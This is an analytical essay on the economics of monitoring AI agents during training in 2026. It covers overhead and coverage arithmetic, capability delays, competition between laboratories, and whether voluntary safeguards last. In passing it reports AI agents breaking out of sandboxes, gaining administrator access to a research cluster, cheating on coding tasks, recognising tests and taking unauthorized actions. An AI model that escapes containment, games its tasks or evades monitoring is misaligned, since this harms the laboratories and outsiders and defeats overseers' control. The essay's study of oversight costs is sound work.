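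Whether monitoring gets cheaper depends on what one measures. The compute a laboratory spends on it is a product:

monitoring compute = overhead × coverage × agentic inference

The three can change independently. In these invented cases, the laboratory starts with 100 units of agentic inference a year.

| Case | Overhead | Coverage | Agentic inference | Monitoring compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 100 | 16 |
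| Cheaper monitors, nothing else changes | 5% | 80% | 100 | 4 |
| Coverage halved | 20% | 40% | 100 | 8 |
| Overhead halves, full coverage, four times the inference | 10% | 100% | 400 | 40 |
| Models become harder to monitor, same growth | 30% | 100% | 400 | 120 |

Raising coverage from 80 to 100 percent would increase the compute used for monitoring by a quarter, and coverage can go no higher. A laboratory can also save compute by reducing coverage, as in the third case, without changing its published overhead.

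Agentic inference has no such ceiling, and it is growing fast. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, measured at list prices, roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October. If all agentic inference grew fourfold and monitoring covered all of it, the overhead would have to fall from 20 to 4 percent to keep monitoring compute constant. Anthropic achieved a larger reduction, but for a task it could define in advance.

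The total compute used for monitoring is therefore likely to rise for some time even if the monitors become much more efficient, but monitoring's share of a laboratory's compute may still fall. In the fourth case, monitoring uses two and a half times as much compute as at the start. If the rest of the laboratory's compute also grows fourfold, monitoring's share falls from 4.3 percent, the middle estimate for OpenAI, to 2.7 percent.

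## How the cost affects competition between laboratories

A laboratory cannot use the same compute both to monitor its models and to improve them, so monitoring delays each new level of capability. The middle estimate of this delay for OpenAI is roughly 10 to 15 days. That is short compared with most leads between laboratories, but a laboratory that expects to gain enormously from being first may resist losing even a few days.

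### The delay from a constant overhead

Suppose that progress depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. A laboratory's effective compute grows by a factor G each year. Its safeguards multiply the compute it needs for the same progress by 1 + x, so it has to wait until its compute has grown by that factor:

delay in years = ln(1 + x) ÷ ln(G)

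Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the middle estimate, monitoring takes 4.3 percent of a laboratory's total compute, equal to 4.5 percent of its other compute, so x is 0.045. If effective compute triples each year, the delay is 0.0440 ÷ 1.0986 = 0.040 years, or about 15 days.

| Case | x | Delay if compute triples each year | Delay if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 0.010 | 3 days | 2 days |
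| Middle estimate | 0.045 | 15 days | 10 days |
| High estimate | 0.096 | 30 days | 21 days |
| 20 percent on all compute | 0.20 | 61 days | 41 days |

The last row would apply only if a laboratory paid the 20 percent on everything it ran, and not just on monitored inference.

These growth factors are realistic. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion, as the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Spending is only a rough guide to computing power. Better algorithms also raise G, which shortens the delay.

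A constant overhead eventually causes a constant delay, because the laboratory's compute keeps growing at the same rate from a slightly lower level. The laboratory keeps the results of its earlier research, so the delay builds up gradually. If progress depends on all the compute it has ever used, and compute triples each year, a 20 percent overhead will put it 39 days behind after one year, and the delay will approach 61 days in later years.

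OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses may together have set it back by as much as 25 days, a longer delay than monitoring causes in the middle case.

### What the formula leaves out

Chip shortages can make the delay longer. A laboratory can avoid the delay by buying 4.5 percent more chips, but if no more are for sale, it has to wait, and its compute probably also grows more slowly. If compute only doubles each year, a 4.5 percent overhead causes a delay of 23 days and a 20 percent overhead causes a delay of 96. Shortages are a real concern. According to Gan, Anthropic's share registration document states that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity.

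Safeguards can also slow experiments without using any compute. If a project must run 50 experiments one after another, and each waits an extra half day for approval or a secure environment, the project finishes 25 days late. These delays could easily exceed the delay from monitoring.

AI can also speed up AI research, so a late model may delay its successor. Gan accounts for this effect in analyzing an 18-month period of rapid progress, in which research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute. By Gan's formula, a 4.5 percent overhead delays the end of the period by about a week. For a period of that length, the delay is the same however strongly AI speeds up research. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, so a laboratory that is a week behind is much further behind in capability near the end of the period than earlier.

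Monitoring can also save time. If it saves two weeks by preventing a mistake like the one that made Anthropic rewind part of Mythos's training, it offsets the whole delay in the middle case.

### Comparison with rivals' leads

*Can AI companies become profitable?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), reports that GPT‑5 was OpenAI's flagship for 127 days in 2025 and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three months. The middle estimate, a delay of 15 days, is about an eighth of those 127 days, so a laboratory would lose only a small part of the time in which it can sell its best model. A 20 percent overhead on all compute would mean a delay of 61 days, nearly half of the 127, and would be a serious handicap.

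Releases are sometimes much closer together. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that at the start of September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, just as Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models. When rivals' releases are this close, a 15-day delay can decide which company has the best model for the next two weeks. Customers who have built their work around one company's models may not switch for so short a time.

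Laboratories also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. A Mozilla report in September 2026 put the best of these just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A 15-day delay would reduce that lead by about an eighth if the open-weight developers kept their own pace. But some of them may rely on copying the leaders' models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing with Claude, and the delay would slow those developers too.

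The lead between countries is probably longer than the lead between laboratories. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group thought the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its models. Monitoring alone would use up little of that lead.

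### Margins, prices and the stock market

OpenAI's promise not to pass its monitoring costs on to customers is fairly easy to keep. Monitoring a training run does not raise the cost of answering another customer question, and competition limits what OpenAI can charge.

OpenAI, however, has little profit to pay for the monitoring. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the company earned about $6 billion while GPT‑5 was its flagship model, and spent about $4 billion of that on inference and the rest on salaries, marketing and administration. That left nothing for research and development, which cost about $15 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI does not expect to be profitable until at least 2030, according to The Next Web, so its investors are in effect paying for the monitoring.

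If OpenAI had monitored at the middle rate throughout 2025, when it spent $16 billion on cloud compute, monitoring would have cost about $690 million, or about 5 percent of its $13.1 billion revenue. This would have added to the company's losses, but it would have been small compared with the cost of the research itself.

The cost of monitoring customers' use rises with every answer. On the rounded figures for GPT‑5, a 2 percent overhead on the $4 billion of inference would have cost $80 million and lowered the gross margin (the share of revenue left after inference costs) from 33 to 32 percent. A 20 percent overhead would have cost $800 million and lowered the margin to 20 percent. OpenAI's promise was about internal research, so the company could still raise prices to pay for monitoring its customers.

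Safeguards may also inconvenience customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. According to Axios, Anthropic's new versions addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and models that refused reasonable requests. A customer whose work is interrupted may well try a rival, so false alarms could cost OpenAI more in lost sales than it spends on compute for the monitors.

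Plans to sell shares to the public make laboratories more sensitive to all these costs. The journalist Alex Heath, in *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), called the 20 percent "a substantial compute tax" and expected that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been listed. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, citing safety concerns and the need for more cooperation between government and industry. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that OpenAI's growing losses also played a part. Anthropic's shares rose when its six-week delay made headlines, which is weak evidence against Heath's expectation.

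### Customers or research: Gan's model

The delay formula assumes that a laboratory takes compute for safety proportionally from all its other work. The laboratory could instead take all of it from customers, without slowing its research. Gan asks which source of compute would take less service away from customers.

In Gan's model, a laboratory starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The 5 percent is plausible, as Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, though the company based this on approximate labels. Total compute doubles every six months. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

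The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It increases as models become more capable, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces it at every later stage. Returns to safety compute diminish quickly. Doubling the share of compute used for safety research from 5 to 10 percent makes this knowledge grow only about a fifth faster, partly because the laboratory would still learn half as much as it does now if it dedicated no compute to safety.

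A regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, their service is reduced immediately, but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point taken delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers can use the extra time, so a point taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the period ends.

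Whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If their share could rise from 45 to 95 percent, they would lose a lot from any delay, so it is better to take the compute from them at the start. If their share would stay at 45 percent, they would lose little by waiting, and capability research should provide some of the compute. The better source changes at a customer share of 63.5 percent.

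Under the first of these assumptions, the regulator takes all the extra compute from customers. Raising the safety share once, to 14.8 percent, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating safety research early, with more than a third of all compute at the start and only 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale, lowers it to 51 percent. Early on, customers lose less because there is less compute and the models are weaker, and the findings can be used for longer to protect against later dangers. If the starting probability is 25 percent rather than 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

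These results depend heavily on judgments. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that strict oversight could lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. This makes safety research powerful in the model, which explains much of the fall to 51 percent. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues, a rule with fixed shares and the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

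Whether the compute for monitoring and containment should come from capability research or from serving customers depends on other assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute at the start, taking the compute from research sacrifices less value, even when customers could use all the freed chips. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But that figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

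Gan's safety compute also differs from OpenAI's monitoring. In Gan's model, safety research produces lasting knowledge, so a laboratory that does it early benefits throughout. Monitoring mostly catches problems in the run it examines, and the laboratory has to repeat it on the next run. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore does not show what the same compute would achieve if used for monitoring.

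The model is more useful for estimating delay. If a laboratory took all the compute for monitoring, 4.3 percent in the middle estimate, from capability research, the 18-month period would end about 15 days late. If it took the compute from customers instead, there would be no delay, but its rivals could win the customers it could no longer serve.

### Rivals that skip the cost

A laboratory risks the most by holding back if the first to build superhuman AI wins most of the market. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories competing for such a prize. Each gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the added danger, because a catastrophe would also destroy the other two. In the model, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

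One laboratory's restraint achieves little in this model. If one laboratory cuts capability research almost to zero, the level that would be best for the three companies together, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three made the same cut.

Monitoring is a far smaller sacrifice. Under Gan's estimate of a lead's value, a laboratory's chance of winning against two equal rivals drops from 33.3 to 32.5 percent if it falls 15 days behind, and to 30.1 percent if it falls 61 days behind.

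Even so, 0.8 percentage points can be worth billions of dollars. Sevilla and colleagues note that a company whose AI could do almost all valuable work might capture trillions of dollars. If the company stood to capture $1 trillion, a 15-day delay would cost it $8 billion in expected value, nearly four times OpenAI's yearly monitoring bill in the middle case. A laboratory that believes it could earn that much could therefore worry more about the delay than about the compute bill.

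There are good reasons to doubt that a few days matter this much. Gan sets the value of a lead at the level that would make the three laboratories choose to spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, rather than measuring it from market data. If each month of lead counted ten times as much, a 15-day delay would reduce the chance of winning to 26 percent. But recent experience suggests that a lead matters less than that, since GPT‑5's lasted only about three months. If customers keep moving to whichever model is best, a laboratory that arrives two weeks late loses about two weeks of sales, not the whole market.

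Requiring every laboratory to monitor and contain its training would remove the advantage of skipping these measures, but laboratories might still race. In Gan's model, when all three laboratories have to put 25 percent of their compute into safety research, they stop serving customers and put the other 75 percent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If the laboratories also agreed on the best common research speed, it would fall to 4 percent. Real laboratories would probably not go as far, because the model gives them no income from customers during the race, and a company that depends on revenue could not stop serving customers. Still, a laboratory could respond to a monitoring requirement by moving some compute from customers to research.

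### OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026

For a short time in August 2026, OpenAI seemed to be paying this cost while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training.

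Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public than OpenAI. An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that if Anthropic alone did not pause, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

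Anthropic's position depended on applying its safeguards, which it had not always done. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company left its filters against help with biological weapons off for 133 million conversations with contractors, over eleven months ending in April 2026. Those filters guard against misuse by people, not against misaligned models, but the lapse shows that a laboratory may not be using a safeguard it has put in writing.

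The companies appeared to differ for about two weeks, until Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its own training. Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onwards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was therefore already giving up training time and product staff for safeguards when it seemed to be carrying on at full speed, so the episode is not evidence of how much a laboratory gains by going without them.

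Rival laboratories can tell little about each other's spending. When OpenAI announced its slowdown, it did not know, as far as the public record shows, that Anthropic had slowed some work too. A laboratory that overestimates how fast its rivals are moving may cut its own safeguards unnecessarily. Steven Adler told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions made case by case.

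Openness can also put a company at a disadvantage. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from the newsletter thezvi, credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. A rival that publishes less may look safer to customers and investors even if it has made the same mistakes.

Slowing down can help a laboratory keep its staff. OpenAI's head of ethics, head of safety systems and chief futurist had all recently left when it announced the pause. According to Axios, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that even more researchers would leave without one. If he is right, keeping those researchers may have made up for some of the research time lost to the pause.

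### Whether a required cost protects large laboratories

Critics of regulation have the opposite worry, that if every company has to pay for safeguards, the largest will benefit because they can afford them most easily. The American Conservative argues that such rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and turn the leading laboratories into a cartel. In Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also warns of a "safety cartel", although he thinks many people in the industry are sincere about the risks. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are calling for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models are undercutting them on price.

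The cost of monitoring compute puts small laboratories at little disadvantage because it scales with their activity. A laboratory that runs a hundredth as many rollouts needs about a hundredth as much monitoring. Fixed costs are a bigger problem for them. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. The comparison below sets that contract and a security team of 150 against two compute budgets, the $50 billion that OpenAI planned for 2026 and the $141 million that the Chinese company MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. It uses an invented figure of $1 million per engineer.

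| Annual cost | Share of a $50 billion compute budget | Share of a $141 million compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring at the middle estimate | 4.3% ($2.1 billion) | 4.3% ($6 million) |
| Outside evaluator at $200 million | 0.4% | 142% |
| 150 security engineers at $1 million each | 0.3% | 106% |

A company of MiniMax's size would need a smaller evaluator and security team than Anthropic, but even a tenth as much of each would cost about a quarter of its compute budget. The full amount would be a very small share of Anthropic's. A rule that required only a certain level of monitoring would therefore be much easier for small companies to meet than one that also required expensive audits and large security teams.

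Exempting less capable models, as OpenAI's own August rules do, would spare most small companies the fixed costs of monitoring and containment. But a company about to cross the capability threshold would have to take on those costs all at once, just as it started to compete with the leaders. The exemption would make it easier to enter the AI business but might discourage companies from trying to reach the frontier.

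David Sacks, an investor, has said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They do, but the rules can still keep new companies out of a thriving industry.

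The American Conservative suggests that open-weight developers may be the real target of the proposed rules. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever called for a ban on open models, and has called the less capable ones "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A monitoring rule would affect open-weight developers less than closed laboratories in one respect. They would have to monitor their own training, but they would not pay to monitor the finished models, because other people run those on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them.

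The cartel argument is stronger against limits on speed than against required spending on safeguards. The American Conservative points out that if all the leading companies slowed down together, each could cut its research spending without fear that a rival would overtake it. Gan's race model supports part of this, because the common research speed that cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent is by construction the speed that best serves the three companies' combined interests. Gan adds that the model has no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show whether customers would gain or lose.

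A monitoring requirement, unlike an agreement to slow down, adds to a company's costs and leaves it free to race with the rest of its compute. Large laboratories could still gain if the requirement's fixed costs kept new rivals out, but they would not get the savings that make a slowdown attractive to a cartel.

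## Whether laboratories keep paying when nobody requires it

OpenAI's monitoring rules are company policy, so the company can relax them. Laboratories will probably keep some monitoring out of self-interest, because a model that cheats or breaks out of its sandbox wastes training and is hard to sell. But a laboratory that considered only its own interests would probably monitor less than OpenAI does now, since much of the benefit goes to outsiders. The record since 2023 suggests that laboratories are better at keeping up safety work that helps them build models than at honouring promises that could require them to stop building.

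### What a laboratory gains by paying

In a post quoted by thezvi, AI security researcher Joshua Saxe described OpenAI's August pause as the behavior of "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". He argued that nobody wants to train models that regularly hack their containers, work together to be less useful to people, and expose the company to security breaches and lawsuits. If he is right, the spending should last as long as models keep misbehaving, even without laws or goodwill to support it.

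His argument is strongest on model quality. An agent that learns to cheat on coding tasks in training may well cheat on customers' tasks too, and the laboratory will have spent compute on rollouts that made its product worse. Monitoring can reveal the cheating in time to repair the tasks or rewind the run. However, a laboratory does not need to read everything for this purpose. A random 5 percent sample has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs 45 times, and reading it takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to read everything. A laboratory that cared only about common faults could therefore cut a 20 percent overhead to about 1 percent.

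Full monitoring coverage matters mainly for rare events, such as a single escape. Laboratories have their own reasons to fear such events. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An agent with that access could destroy months of work or expose a model's weights to theft.

The legal motive has been weaker so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the July incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threat of lawsuits on that scale should make laboratories more careful, but shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the victims might bear part of the loss.

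Amodei also wants liability to depend on whether a company took reasonable care, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a rule, monitoring records could help a laboratory that acted on its alerts and hurt one that ignored them. Insurers could strengthen the incentive to monitor by charging more to laboratories that don't, but there is little public evidence that they do this for training.

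Investors have at least tolerated the cost of delaying training. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even allowing for index funds' purchases that day, it is hard to interpret the rise as a sign that investors objected to the delay.

Customers have less influence over monitoring in particular. They notice when a model deletes their files, but they cannot tell whether a model behaves well because of monitoring, better training or luck.

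Staff are better placed than outsiders to judge a laboratory's practices, because they can see what happens inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this imitation a "Race to the Top". Fortune reports that Anthropic now says it has built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's. This may be an example of such imitation, but Anthropic's own incidents would have been reason enough to build one. thezvi cautions that applicants may praise a practice because they want to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters.

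Pressure from staff also depends on who stays. The pseudonymous commentator janus was surprised that OpenAI slowed down first, because janus had the impression that most of the people there who were very worried about losing control of AI had already left. Each departure leaves one fewer person inside to object to the next cut, though it can also embarrass the company, as when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (UA.News).

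Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, accepts that incentives moved OpenAI but does not find this reassuring. He replied to Saxe that for a long time the company had not taken even the precautions that would have served its own interests, and that it moved towards them only after the disaster. Incentives had some effect, but "That is not the same as the system working." The events of July support him. OpenAI already had monitors and did not run them on the evaluations that went wrong, although staff had seen warning signs in May. If companies correct such mistakes only after an accident, self-interest will not protect people from an accident too large to learn from.

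### Why the spending may lapse

The gap between a laboratory's interests and everyone's can be written as two conditions. Suppose monitoring costs C a year and prevents n serious incidents a year, each of which would cost the laboratory L and outsiders E:

the laboratory gains if n × L > C

everyone together gains if n × (L + E) > C

The middle estimate of OpenAI's monitoring cost is $2.1 billion a year. In a hypothetical example, a serious incident would cost the laboratory $5 billion and outsiders $15 billion. The laboratory would break even if monitoring prevented one incident every 2.4 years. Counting outsiders' losses as well, one every 9.5 years would be enough. If monitoring prevented one every five years, it would save $4 billion a year in total but only $1 billion for the laboratory, so a purely self-interested laboratory would cut back. The laboratory's saving is smaller than the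 total whenever outsiders would bear part of the harm.

The laboratory also has to guess n, and its guess will probably fall as memories of July's Hugging Face incident fade. Successful monitoring makes this worse, because a year without incidents looks much the same whether the monitors prevented them or there were none to prevent. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, warned in August that people tire of reading false or minor alerts and stop looking. This has not had time to happen on a large scale. The September breach came two months after the Hugging Face incident, and while such incidents keep happening, nobody at OpenAI is likely to think the monitors unnecessary.

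Monitoring can also delay training when it detects a problem. The alert about the September breach led OpenAI to pause for 11 days. With a less sensitive monitor, it might have kept training, unaware of the problem. A manager with a deadline may therefore prefer a monitor that detects fewer problems, even if compute is free.

Going public adds to the pressure to cut monitoring. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it still faces months of presenting its accounts to new investors. Those accounts will include the cost of monitoring but not the incidents it prevents. However, in the middle estimate, monitoring is a small part of OpenAI's compute budget, so cutting it would do little to make the company profitable. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November and has to answer to public shareholders.

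Most seriously, a laboratory can cut monitoring without anyone outside noticing. It can check agents less often, use a smaller reviewer model, exempt more kinds of work or leave overnight alerts until morning. Investors, insurers and customers cannot punish a cut they do not know about, so only the staff are likely to resist it.

### What laboratories have promised and done

**OpenAI's superalignment pledge.** In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured so far. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent monitoring overhead of 2026. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources,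 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. If a laboratory's compute triples each year, 20 percent of the original amount is less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 0.7 percent after three. OpenAI also didn't regularly publish how much compute the team received, so the public learned of the shortfall only when the team broke up. This is a reason to doubt any promise about compute, but it is weaker evidence about monitoring, because the team was working on a future problem, while monitors protect training runs that OpenAI needs now.

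A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites the clause as a sign that competitive pressure has entered AI companies' own rules.

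OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, so there is no record of how strictly it would apply these conditions. It would also decide for itself whether they were met. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The August monitoring rules went beyond the framework, and OpenAI plans to revise the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security together. If the revised framework keeps the clause, OpenAI could cite a rival's carelessness as grounds for reducing monitoring.

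In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. It removed the promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. He had hoped the policy would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had followed.

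Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies, gave a different reason. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, he wrote that the promise had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments, without making anyone much safer. Monitoring could create similar pressure to understate what it finds if every serious alert leads to a pause. Anthropic still promises to keep the original commitments when it has a substantial lead over its rivals, which is when keeping them would set it back least.

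Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Tech Trenches concedes that these dates do not prove that money caused the change. Kaplan's explanation is damaging even without that proof, because it means competition alone was enough to end the promise. But monitoring could survive the same pressure, because it delays a company by perhaps two weeks, while keeping a promise to pause could lose the company its place among the leaders.

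OpenAI steadily expanded its monitoring in the three months after August. By 18 November, according to OpenAI, it covered every internal deployment that used tools. The August rules had required this coverage only for Astra.

Other practices became firmer too. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published guidelines for RL training at the end of September that called safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November every research job that used a model as an agent needed an approved safety case. This is the best evidence that the spending will last, because OpenAI did more than it had announced and no law set the level. But public attention was intense throughout this period, with a second breach in the middle of it, so we can infer little about what the company will do after two quiet years.

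The six-week delay, staff transfers and 14-day wait that Anthropic committed to on 30 November were all voluntary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead at stake is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. WPXI reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025, although Anthropic's smaller research projects continued.

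Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Companies have done both less and more than they committed to in writing, so their commitments have been a poor guide to what they do. Anthropic's measures do not commit it to any level of monitoring, and most had barely begun when it announced them.

Amodei has defended Anthropic by listing costly choices it made, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The biology filters are an awkward example because Anthropic had left them off for 133 million conversations with contractors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had compiled a list of counterexamples, including the removal of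 the pause promise and deals for $500 billion of compute.

### The case for leaving it to the laboratories

People who oppose outside rules can point out that laboratories have already paid for monitoring, lost weeks of training and moved staff without such rules. By Saxe's argument, laboratories do this because misbehaving models are their own problem, and they have the data and engineers to deal with it. Janus favours voluntary slowdowns, preferably without regulation, so that the decisions rest with people who understand what is going on and can adapt quickly.

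OpenAI may have changed how it screens its riskiest training runs within about two months of announcing the August monitoring system. A law that required the August design might have kept an inferior system in place for years, or made laboratories pay for both systems.

Rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept a separate policy for its own use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers duties under the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If a legal minimum became the normal standard, companies might feel less need to exceed it. Rules could discourage voluntary openness too. In December OpenAI published measurements of its pretraining progress, although this gave rivals a clearer view of its position (thezvi,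 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Lawyers might advise against such disclosures if a regulator could use the data.

A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden much state law. Critics saw this as regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

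These are good reasons not to fix the design of a monitoring system in law. They are less convincing as reasons to oppose a required minimum level of coverage, which would leave the engineering to the laboratories. Expertise also did not prevent the failure in July, when the people who understood the systems best had access to the warning signs.

### The case that voluntary restraint cannot hold

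Rodriguez makes the opposite case, based on the pressure each company faces from its rivals. Every week that one laboratory holds back, the others can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. All of them may agree that a slower pace would be safer, but none wants to slow down first. As an example, she says OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests.

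She expects the pressure to increase as AI does more of the research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. A laboratory that pauses for a month today lets its rivals get about a month ahead. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the rival could make as much progress during that month as it now makes in several.

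That argument applies better to pauses than to monitoring. Suppose that a laboratory's effective compute grows by a constant factor each year. A rival that skips monitoring has 4.5 percent more effective compute for its other work, using the middle estimate, however fast the field is moving. A rival that keeps going during an 11-day pause gains more as growth speeds up:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from monitoring | Rival's advantage from skipping monitoring | Rival's advantage after an 11-day pause |
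|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 days | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 10 times | 7 days | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 times | 3.5 days | 4.5% | 15% |

The last column assumes that a pause stops all progress, so it overstates the losses from OpenAI's actual pauses. Even so, the table suggests that faster competition is more likely to make laboratories unwilling to pause after an alarm than to make them drop the monitors. A laboratory could keep spending the full 20 percent and get much less safety if its staff read the alerts and let the run continue.

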